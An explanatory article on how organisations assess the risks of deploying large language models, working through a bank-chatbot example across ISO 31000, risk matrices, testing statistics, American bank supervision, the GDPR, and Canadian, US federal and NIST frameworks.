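# Risk assessment for deploying large language models, and the authority of the bodies that set it

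## What a risk assessment of a language model deployment consists of

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. This lets it answer questions, draft letters, summarise files and write software, and banks, hospitals, employers and public offices now use such models in their daily work. In a risk assessment, an organisation identifies what could go wrong in a planned use, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and judges whether the risk is tolerable. The assessment starts before launch and continues for as long as the model is in use. Standards bodies, regulators and legislatures have each published versions of this process, which differ in vocabulary and, much more, in legal force, but largely follow the same order of steps.

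The usual reference for that order is ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), a short guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. It covers any kind of risk in any kind of organisation. A later standard, ISO/IEC 23894, adapts the sequence to AI, as *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also used ISO 31000 as the method for its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025).

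### The sequence of steps

Suppose a bank wants an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about accounts, cards and fees, and expects 50,000 conversations a month. The bank first defines the scope: which questions the assistant will handle, which records it can read, and whether it can do anything besides reply. At this stage it also writes down its risk criteria, the limits on the risk it will accept. ISO 31000 puts this step before any analysis. If the bank waited until it had test results, it would be tempted to set limits that those results meet.

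The assessment itself has three steps. Identification produces a register of possible problems and their sources. Analysis estimates the likelihood and consequences of each one. Evaluation compares the results with the criteria to determine which risks need further action.

Treatment comes next, and the EDPS lists four options: avoid the risk, mitigate it, transfer it (to an insurer, for instance) or accept it. To mitigate a risk, the bank adds a safeguard, checks whether it worked, and repeats this if the remaining risk is still too high. The check is necessary because, as ISO notes in its definition of a control, controls do not always have the effect that people intend or assume. Someone must then accept or refuse the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after treatment. The EDPS notes that an institution may find that no reasonable measure is enough and that it needs a different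 solution. Monitoring continues through the life of the assistant, and consultation and record-keeping accompany every step.

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's objectives, but leaves open what those are. A customer's loss therefore counts only to the extent that the bank has made protecting customers one of its objectives. The EDPS guidance assumes that the objective is to handle personal data without infringing people's fundamental rights. The EU's AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, without mentioning objectives. Because these definitions differ, two assessments can follow the same steps and measure different things.

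### Model, system and deployment

An assessor also has to specify whether the assessment covers the model, the system or the deployment. The model is the trained network, a large set of numerical parameters. The system is the model together with the software that lets people use it, including the instructions it receives, the databases it can search and the filters on its output. One system can contain several models. The EDPS gives the example of a voice translator in which one model turns speech into text, another translates the text and a third turns the translation back into speech. The deployment is the system in use in one organisation, with particular users, data and powers.

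Risk changes at each of these levels. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in a system that can write to a database. So even if the model tests well, the bank learns little about what happens once the assistant can open customer records.

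Neither the provider nor the deployer can do the whole assessment alone, because each has knowledge the other lacks. The provider, the company that develops the model or system and puts it on the market, knows how it trained the model and what its own tests found. The deployer, here the bank, knows its customers, its records and the consequences of a wrong answer. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025) advises deployers to verify that the provider has dealt with risks in the training data. The report was written for the board of EU data protection authorities but does not state the board's official position. A checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes more specific questions about what a company has received about a bought-in model, such as documentation, usage limits and the results of evaluations (tests of what a model can do or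 how it behaves), and how that material enters the company's own risk process.

This division between provider and deployer was less of a problem for older safety methods. The maker of a brake controller starts from an intended use and derives the hazards, test conditions and tolerable failure rate from it. The provider of a general-purpose model cannot do this, because the same model may serve a bank, a school and a law firm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that this range of uses makes comprehensive testing before deployment very difficult, and adds that a fault in one widely used model can pass into every application that depends on it. In practice the provider tests for general tendencies and dangerous abilities, and the deployer tests its own use. Both can miss problems that arise only from the combination of model and use, unless a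 contract or a law makes somebody responsible for them.

### Lists of known failures

Few organisations identify risks from a blank page. They start from lists of failures that others have already seen, and six kinds recur.

The most familiar risk is a false statement, such as when the assistant quotes a nonexistent fee as fluently as a real one. Data leakage can mean that a model reproduces private text from its training data. In a bank, it is more likely to mean that the search component fetches another customer's record, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang stress that a defence against the first does not prevent the second. Output is biased when answers differ between groups of people. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) uses "discrimination" only for differences that leave a particular group worse off.

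Prompt injection is an attack in which the application treats an outsider's text as instructions. The attacker can type the text directly, or hide it in a document or email that the system later reads. Misuse covers users who use a working assistant to do harm, for example by drafting convincing fraud messages in the bank's style. The last kind arises with agents, which are systems in which the model can call tools and act. An agent with permission to move money can misread a sentence and make a wrong payment.

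Two of the best-known lists come from computer security. OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, publishes a Top 10 of risks for applications built on language models. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics that attackers use against AI systems. Both are most useful for risks that involve an attacker, so an assessor needs other sources for unfair treatment or error. The US standards institute NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks and, separately, a broader list of twelve risks of generative AI. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang checked their survey against OWASP, ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy, and sorted the attacks into the eight stages where they arise, from data collection to maintenance.

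A list of known risks is only a starting point. Barberá's worked example is a fictional kitchen equipment company that wants a customer chatbot with access to its customer database. The company draws a diagram of where personal data flows, brings together its engineers, designers, and security and privacy specialists, with customers' representatives if possible, and picks eight privacy risks from a longer catalogue. Barberá then tells the group to keep asking what else could go wrong. Some assessments may also make the opposite mistake of copying in every listed risk, whether or not it applies. To address this, *LITMUS* (2026) proposes a method that checks each pairing of a use and a risk against published evidence, so that an auditor can trace why an entry is in the register.

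### The risk matrix

To rank the entries, most organisations use a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The EDPS and Barberá both print the same one, with four grades of severity and four of likelihood (unlikely, low, high and very high). It works like this:

| Severity of the harm | How the grid rates the risk |
|---|---|
| Very limited | Low, or medium once the likelihood is very high |
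| Limited | Low if the event is unlikely, medium at low likelihood, high above that |
| Significant | Medium if the event is unlikely, high at low likelihood, very high above that |
| Very significant | Very high, whatever the likelihood |

The EDPS describes risk as likelihood multiplied by impact, but the grid gives impact more weight than likelihood. An unlikely event with the gravest impact rates "very high", while a near-certain event with the mildest impact rates only "medium". This weighting reflects a defensible value judgement that irreversible harm to people always deserves attention.

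Barberá's example of a kitchen company shows how coarse the result can be. The company scores each risk from 1 to 4 on seven probability criteria, such as frequency of use and data quality, and averages the scores. All eight risks average between 2.0 and 2.3, which counts as "low". The company then scores severity on eleven criteria, but a high score on any of seven critical ones overrides the average, so that milder scores don't hide a grave harm. The override raises every risk from "limited" to "significant". All eight risks therefore fall in the same "high" cell of the matrix, which doesn't rank them against each other. The scores are invented for illustration, but real assessors who give similar middling scores on similar forms will have the same problem.

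*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) replaces likelihood with autonomy, meaning how much the model does without a person, because this is easier to observe. At level 0 the model only helps with what the user is already doing. At level 1 it makes suggestions that a person must approve, at level 2 it works alone while a person watches, and at level 3 nobody checks the output before it takes effect. The paper also grades impact on three levels, from errors with minimal or reversible effects to errors with severe consequences for safety, reliability or legal compliance. Risk rises with both autonomy and impact, through four classes: minimal, low, medium and high. The minimal class needs only ordinary quality management, while the high class needs comprehensive validation, fallback mechanisms and a structured safety argument.

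Two examples illustrate the framework. A tool that checks engineering requirements and proposes rewordings is at level 1, because an engineer approves each change, and has medium impact, because a bad requirement affects later work. The framework rates it low risk. A system that tells people without legal training whether a law applies to them is at level 3 and has high impact, because its users cannot spot a mistake. The framework rates it high risk. The bank's assistant resembles the legal tool because customers read its answers directly and mostly cannot check them. If it drafted replies for a clerk to approve instead, it would move two columns away from the high-risk corner without any change to the model.

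The framework's main merit is that it ties risk to the use, but it omits exposure and the model's actual error rate. Conventional safety engineering assesses severity, controllability and exposure. Otten and colleagues match the first two to impact and autonomy, but they include no axis for exposure, which they read as the frequency or scale of use. A tool that answers ten questions a month can therefore fall in the same cell as one that answers 50,000, and a reliable model in the same cell as a poor one, so the bank has to count uses and errors separately. The framework is a quick way to sort proposals, though Otten and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs validation and cannot yet measure how mature an application is.

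### What a clean test can show

Suppose the bank defines a serious failure as an answer that discloses another customer's data, or that misstates a fee or a right in a way that could cost the customer money. It runs 1,000 test conversations and finds no serious failures.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p*, the largest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures, is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. It is roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. If 1,000 tests all pass, the upper bound is about 3 in 1,000, and at that rate 50,000 conversations would produce about 150 failures.

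| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures a month not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 15 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

The bound is an upper limit, so the true number may be zero, but the bank cannot rule out 150 a month on this evidence. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. One failure in those 30,000 would raise the bound to about eight a month. Even an assistant that fails on average once in 30,000 conversations, a third of the target rate, has only a 37% chance of completing the tests without a failure.

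This assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and either assumption can fail. If the 1,000 tests are really 100 situations, each run ten times, and failures depend on the situation, the bank has closer to 100 independent tests, and the bound rises back to 1,500 a month. Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work at a Spanish bank and an insurer, recommend running the same task repeatedly to estimate how a model's answers are distributed. They warn that rare events may never appear in the sample, and that nobody outside the provider can verify that runs of a closed model are independent.

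One experiment shows how much the wording of a request matters. The researchers described a borrower with an income of €60,000, annual debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments, supplied the classification rules, and asked a small Google model for the risk category. The ratio of debt payments to income is 40%, so the correct answer was "medium". They ran several phrasings of the request 100 times each at three settings of randomness. The share of correct answers depended strongly on the phrasing, and telling the model to review the ratio did not eliminate the errors and in some cases made them more frequent. A bank that tests its assistant only with tidy questions from its own staff will therefore not learn how it handles less tidy ones.

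A failure rate measured in ordinary use does not cover attackers, who choose their inputs and repeat whatever works. The bank therefore also needs red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail. Red-teaming finds weaknesses but does not measure how often the system fails, and Bengio and colleagues caution that finding no weaknesses does not show that the risk is low.

For misuse, the assessor estimates how much harm the model adds to what people could already do without it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for doing this. The assessor chooses scenarios, breaks each into parameters, quantifies the risk without the model, picks measurable indicators, uses them to estimate how much risk the model adds, and combines the results into a total. Much of the input is expert judgement, so the totals are less certain than a count of failed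 tests.

### Safeguards, residual risk and the decision to launch

Suppose the bank's criteria, written at the start, allow at most five serious failures a month. One hundred and fifty is far above that limit, so the bank turns to risk treatment. It removes the model's ability to move money. It restricts searches to the logged-in customer's records and enforces this in ordinary software, so that no wording of a question can bypass the restriction. It takes fees from a database instead of the model's memory, and sends questions about fraud, debt or complaints to a person.

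The bank then repeats its 1,000 ordinary tests and again finds no failures. The bound stays at 150 because the failure count was already zero. Measuring the effect of safeguards requires tests hard enough to produce failures, so the bank writes 2,000 difficult conversations and runs them with and without the safeguards. Suppose 40 fail without them and 4 fail with them. Garcia-Lorite and Merino define the effectiveness of a control as one minus the ratio of the two rates, which here gives 90%. Applying that reduction to the earlier bound would lower it from 150 to 15. This step is weak because it assumes that the safeguards catch rare everyday failures as well as they catch provoked ones, and because four failures are too few to estimate the percentage precisely. Even if the bank accepts the new bound, it is still above five.

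The bank could pay for 30,000 tests, have clerks approve the answers, or launch on a small scale. If the failure rate is at most 0.3%, the bank can allow about 1,600 conversations a month and expect no more than five failures. If staff read all of those conversations and find nothing serious, the conversations count as further tests, so the upper bound falls and the bank can allow more. If staff continued to find no failures, the assistant would reach its full 50,000 conversations a month in the fifth month, after staff had read nearly 50,000. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 conversations would probably not get that far, because staff would find about five failures before then. The bank should therefore decide beforehand how it will respond to a single failure.

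Someone eventually has to accept the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. In Barberá's example, all the safeguards together reduce the kitchen company's risks only to "medium", which its criteria do not allow. A lower rating is hard to reach because the matrix rates a limited harm "low" only if there is no evidence that it has ever happened. Barberá lists further options, including stronger controls, insurance and better monitoring. Another is to reconsider whether the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance after all, and to document the reasons. That may be sensible, or the organisation may be adjusting its tolerance to fit the result, and the documentation may not show which.

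A written record at least lets an outsider tell them apart later. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) compares AI companies with industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where developers argue in writing that a system is safe enough, and says AI companies should likewise document every action taken on residual risks. For the bank, the record would name the executive who accepted the risk, the bound the decision was based on, and the conditions that would reverse it, such as a new version of the model. The tests describe one model with one set of instructions, so the count of clean conversations restarts from zero when the provider changes the model.

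### Four questions about authority

Nothing described so far obliges the bank to do any of this, or to do it honestly. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before they release a model. Whether anyone outside the organisation can overrule such a decision depends on which body set the rule. These bodies can be compared on four questions: whether there is a legal duty to carry out the assessment; whether the organisation itself, an auditor it pays, or a public authority checks it; what the sanction is for omitting it or doing it badly; and whether anyone has ever used that sanction.

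ISO 31000 is a guideline, so organisations have no duty to follow it and face no penalty for ignoring it. ISO states that they cannot use it for certification, though auditors may use it as a benchmark. ISO confirmed the text in 2023 and is now rewriting it; the new draft of *Risk management* (2026) reached committee stage in January. The EDPS guidance is also not binding in itself, but it is based on a binding regulation. That regulation requires EU institutions to identify and reduce the risks of their data processing and to be able to demonstrate that they did. An institution that cannot reduce a risk by reasonable means must consult the EDPS before it goes ahead.

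## Older rules extended to language models: banks, privacy law and government use, 2011 to 2026

Several regulators could demand a risk assessment of a language model before any legislature had passed an AI statute. Bank supervisors and data protection authorities already had powers over the organisations that began to use these models, and governments could set rules for their own departments. Each had an assessment method designed for other systems, such as credit scoring or customer databases, and had to decide how far that method applied to language models.

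### Model risk in American banks

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. The guidance dealt with credit scorecards, pricing formulas and loss forecasts, all of which turn data into numerical estimates. It attributed model risk to errors in a model and to the use of a sound model for a purpose it does not fit.

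SR 11-7 called for sound model development, independent validation and governance at banks. Developers had to document a model's purpose, theory and data, and test it before use. People who had not built the model and did not depend on it then had to validate it by examining whether its design made sense, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with what later happened (outcomes analysis). The board and senior managers had to set policies, keep an inventory of models and have auditors check the whole process. The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who are competent to find a fault and have enough standing to get it fixed. Insurers, asset managers and financial technology firms copied the method because they had nothing else as concrete, according to *SR 11-7 Just Got Replaced After 15 Years* (2026), an article by RiskTemplate, which sells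 compliance templates.

SR 11-7 lacked the force of law, but examiners could criticise a bank for inadequate validation, and a bank that ignored the criticism risked a formal order.

A language model doesn't fit this scheme neatly because its output is text, and a bank could argue that the bank assistant was not a "model". That argument would have made little difference. According to State of AI, an online wiki, a 2021 OCC handbook had already told examiners that even an AI system outside the definition needed risk management in proportion to the function it supported.

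Validation was harder to transfer. A validator can read the formula behind a scorecard and judge whether it makes sense, but a bank that rents a language model cannot see its parameters, and seeing them would not let it explain a wrong fee. Outcomes analysis is easier to transfer because it requires only the model's answers. Garcia-Lorite and Merino adapt it by grouping the answers from their repeated runs by meaning and treating the groups' shares as a probability distribution. They then change the request, using slight rewordings, plausible user remarks, demographic details or stress scenarios, and measure how far the distribution shifts.

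Suppose the bank asks its assistant 200 times what a cash withdrawal abroad costs, and then another 200 times with the customer's age, 78, added. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Answer | Plain question | Age added | Cost to the bank of each such answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fee | 92% | 83% | $0 |
| Referral to a clerk | 6% | 8% | $4 |
| Wrong fee | 2% | 9% | $20 |

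One of the paper's measures, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns of shares: ½ × (9 + 2 + 7) = 9%. That is the smallest share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. Multiplying each share by its cost gives an expected loss of $0.64 per question in the plain version and $2.12 with the age added. A customer's age should not change a fee, so a validator would want an explanation. The total variation distance doesn't explain the difference, and it depends on how the answers are grouped. Garcia-Lorite and Merino grouped them by hand and say the grouping itself needs validation.

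### The withdrawal of SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance, announced in the OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the old outline of development, validation and governance but applies more narrowly. It defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method, which leaves out spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also exclude generative and agentic AI because they consider it "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC withdrew its 2021 handbook booklet at the same time.

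The new guidance is also weaker for the models it does cover. It contains no enforceable standards, and the OCC adds that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In March 2026 examiners could have used SR 11-7 to question the bank about its assistant, but by May no model risk guidance applied to it.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the exclusion as leaving generative and agentic tools under the risk management and governance expectations that apply to everything a bank does. Those expectations are broad and give a bank little help in deciding how many test conversations are enough. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must work out the problems of agents for themselves. It also cites a finding that American lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978%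 between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps. A bank that hopes to transfer the risk to an insurer should therefore check its policy first. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

By the summer, examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI governance, outside vendors and "kill switches" in routine examinations, according to Tolomia (2026) in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*. State regulators supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already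 have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners had the tools to check these systems without new rules.

### The examiners' framework of November 2026

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its own examiners. The framework is meant mainly for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. Its title is the American government's new term for AI. The OCC says it prepared the document with AI assistance and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

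The framework groups sixteen components, from data governance to internal audit, under six "pillars". The right-hand column below applies them to the bank's assistant.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | What this could mean for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | A written list of permitted topics and records, and of the conditions for suspending it |
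| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unfit | The consequences of a wrong fee or a disclosed record |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Software that limits searches to the logged-in customer |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named executive who receives incident reports |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and carry on | A way to switch the assistant off and send customers to staff |
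| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Repeated tests, checks on the vendor, internal audit |

Most of this is ordinary bank supervision. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, because it changes risks that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. The framework is more distinctive in how it sorts uses. It suggests rating them by their potential consequences, how much agency the bank has handed over and how closely people oversee the system, with less weight on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting.

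Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the factors that can enter the rating, including whether a decision is reversible, its effect on customers, the sensitivity of the data, how well the output can be explained, and what the system has permission to do. The framework also contains definitions and a method for sorting uses into risk tiers, but the OCC labels both "illustrative". A bank can therefore keep its own tiers, and an examiner would check whether they make sense.

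On these factors, a middle tier seems right for the restricted version of the assistant. It handles financial data and answers customers directly, without anyone's approval. The bank can refund a customer who relied on a wrong fee, but it cannot undo the disclosure of another customer's record. The assistant's narrow permissions reduce the risk because it cannot move money. Permission to make payments would put it in the top tier. Having clerks approve its replies would lower its tier, as it lowers the rating on the autonomy scale of Otten and colleagues.

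The framework distinguishes two arrangements for human control. With a "human in the loop", a person approves each output before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", a person watches the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. Morrison Foerster notes that the choice can depend on consequences, autonomy, reversibility and the volume of use. Volume is decisive for the assistant, because approving 50,000 conversations a month at one minute each would take more than 830 hours, the work of five or six full-time clerks. Watching takes less staff time, but a customer reads a reply within seconds, so the person watching can rarely stop a bad one. That person can still suspend the assistant and correct the error afterwards, which may be enough for a wrong fee but is too late for a disclosed record, so the bank has to rely on the software restriction to prevent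 disclosure.

The testing component does not set a number of tests or a pass mark. The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. The framework also notes that a vendor may update its model continuously and that the same question can produce different answers, so a bank may need to adapt its scorecard validation schedule for these models. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm, which a thousand conversations without a problem cannot rule out.

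The framework uses the word "may" throughout because it imposes no duties on banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable requirements, and that banks are not expected to assess themselves with it. A sensible bank will still read it, since it shows what an examiner may ask. The OCC's authority comes from older law, which lets it act against unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner therefore cannot fault the bank for leaving out one of the sixteen components, but can object if the assistant's failures endanger the bank or break consumer law.

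Even that objection has become harder to make. The OCC and the FDIC have adopted standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. A missing risk assessment is a concern of the second kind. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the regulators to drop these limits, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of the growing risks that AI makes possible, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Government examiners therefore inspect American banks' language models unusually closely but have little power to insist on a risk assessment.

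### Data protection impact assessments

European privacy law, by contrast, makes the assessment a legal duty but has no resident examiners to check it. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The bank is the controller for customers' questions to the assistant, while the provider is normally the controller for the text used to train the model, so one product can need a separate assessment from each company.

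The GDPR always requires an assessment in three cases: systematic and extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health or criminal records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. These are only examples, so in 2017 the EU's data protection authorities published nine warning signs, including large scale, new technology, vulnerable people and highly personal data. A use with two of them usually needs an assessment. The bank's assistant has at least three, since it applies a new technology to the financial data of many thousands of customers.

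The assessment must contain four things:

- a systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes;
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
- the measures that will address those risks.

The second item has no counterpart in the bank guidance. SR 11-7 dealt with whether a model worked, but Article 35 also requires the bank to assess whether it needs the data at all. An assistant can explain card fees without reading a customer's transactions, so good test results would not make access to them necessary. The controller must also consult its data protection officer, if it has one, and seek the views of the people affected where appropriate. It must review the assessment when the risk changes, which for a language model could mean every new version.

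Under Article 36, if the assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, the controller must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. The authority has up to eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases, and can prohibit the processing. The authority therefore makes the final decision on the worst risks. But the organisation rates the remaining risk itself, and it has a reason to choose "medium" because that rating requires no consultation. Barberá's kitchen company, whose risks all ended at "medium", would not have had to consult the authority.

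A company that omits the assessment or the consultation can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum doubles for breaches of the GDPR's basic principles, such as using personal data without a legal basis.

In 2023 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office applied Article 35, which the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU, to a chatbot. Snap had added My AI, built on an OpenAI model, to Snapchat, a messaging app that many teenagers use. In October 2023 the office provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks before launch, particularly those to children aged 13 to 17, and warned that it might order the company to stop. Snap rewrote its assessment, and in May 2024 the office accepted the new version and closed the case without a penalty. The law requires an assessment before launch, but the chatbot had been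 online for about a year by the time Snap had an acceptable one. The threat of an order still led Snap to write a more thorough assessment, which voluntary guidance may not have done.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in September 2024 into whether Google, as the provider, should have carried out an impact assessment before using Europeans' personal data to develop its language model PaLM 2. A provider's training practices also matter to deployers. The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that unlawful training can affect the lawfulness of later use. The Board expects deployers to make appropriate checks on how the provider developed the model.

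An assessment by a large customer can also change a product. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, commissioned an assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and documents. The assessment found four high risks in December 2024, and SURF advised its members not to use the tool for the time being. After Microsoft made changes, SURF lowered its risk rating in September 2025 and advised caution instead. A single university would have had trouble getting the same attention from Microsoft.

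### Italy's case against ChatGPT

In the best-known privacy case over a language model, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not informed people about its use of their data, had no evident legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. It also noted that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people. The case did not depend on a missing impact assessment.

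OpenAI blocked access from Italy. On 11 April the Garante set out conditions for lifting the order, including a clear notice, a legal basis for using people's data, a way for them to object to that use, and age checks. OpenAI met enough of them to restore the service on 28 April.

The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, had not met its transparency duties, had not reported the March 2023 breach to the Garante and had no adequate age checks. The regulator also ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and appealed, and in March 2026 a court in Rome annulled it.

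The order to stop achieved more than the fine. It took effect within days, while OpenAI was trying to win users, and OpenAI made visible changes to the product in under a month. The fine came 21 months after the order, and a court overturned it. For a company deciding how seriously to take a privacy assessment, the risk of having to switch off its product may therefore matter more than the percentage of turnover it could be fined under the statute.

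### Canada's scored questionnaire

Governments can also impose assessments on themselves. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or help make an administrative decision about a person. The assessment is an online questionnaire, and departments must publish the results.

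One set of questions raises the score. It covers the kind of decision, the people affected, the data, and how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. A separate set awards points for mitigation, such as consultation, data quality checks and procedures for appeal. If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines one of four levels:

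| Level | Score | Expected effect of the decision | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system may decide without a person |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | The system may decide without a person, after peer review |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision; the department's deputy head approves the system |
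| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision; more extensive peer review; the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, approves the system |

This assessment attaches specific duties to each result, unlike a risk matrix that ends with a colour. The scoring can have odd effects at the boundaries between levels. A system that scores 55% is at level III, where a person must make the final decision. Enough mitigation points lower the score to about 47%, which is level II, where the system may decide alone. Good documentation of consultation and data quality can therefore remove the requirement for a human decision, although neither makes the effects of a wrong decision easier to reverse.

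The directive was written for systems that grant, refuse or rank, and it covers language models only when they do such work. A benefits office that used a version of the bank's assistant to explain the rules would not need an assessment, but it would have to complete one if the assistant summarised applications and recommended which to refuse. The boundary is less clear in practice, because someone who receives a wrong explanation may never apply, and then there is no decision to assess. A department that ignores the directive faces consequences within the government. The directive sets no fines and does not bind private companies.

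### High-impact AI in American federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget issued the American equivalent, memo M-25-21, on 3 April 2025 to replace a memo from the Biden administration. It is meant to speed up the use of AI in government, and its strict rules apply only to "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memo lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular use on the list does not meet the definition.

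For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment and monitor the system afterwards. It must also train the operators, provide human oversight, offer people a way to appeal, and take account of feedback from users and the public. The impact assessment covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and the costs. The memo also requires a review of the assessment by someone in the agency who did not work on the system, and formal acceptance of the risk by an official, both of which ISO 31000 leaves to the organisation.

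Agencies had 365 days to comply, until 3 April 2026. After that they must stop any high-impact use that does not meet the requirements, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies must report waivers to the budget office and publish summaries of them.

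An order to stop is formally a stronger sanction than anything in the bank examiners' framework, but the agency applies it to itself. Its own officials decide whether a use is high-impact, whether the assessment is adequate and whether to grant a waiver. Agencies also supply the public evidence of compliance through yearly inventories of their AI uses, which record whether each high-impact use has undergone testing and an impact assessment. Outsiders can count the gaps in these entries, but they cannot tell from an entry marked as complete how hard the tests were or what risk the official accepted.

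## The NIST framework and its generative AI profile, 2023 to 2026

Unlike banks and federal agencies, most American organisations have no overseer who may ask about their language models. Many of them borrow their method from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department that calibrates instruments, sells reference materials and publishes technical guidelines. NIST has no regulatory power, so it cannot inspect a company's chatbot, order changes to it or fine anyone. A 2020 law directed it to write a risk framework for AI, and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) appeared that January. NIST had drafted most of it before ChatGPT launched, so it covers AI systems in general.

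### The four functions

The framework defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the magnitude of its consequences, and it counts harm to individuals, communities and the environment. A bank using it would therefore count a customer's loss even if that loss didn't affect the bank's own objectives, which ISO's definition doesn't require.

NIST divides the work into four functions, which contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. The subcategories describe outcomes and leave the method to the organisation. For example, one subcategory is "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented."

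| Function | What the organisation does | What it should have afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility, trains staff, lists its AI systems | Executives who answer for risk decisions, and rules on how much assessment each use needs |
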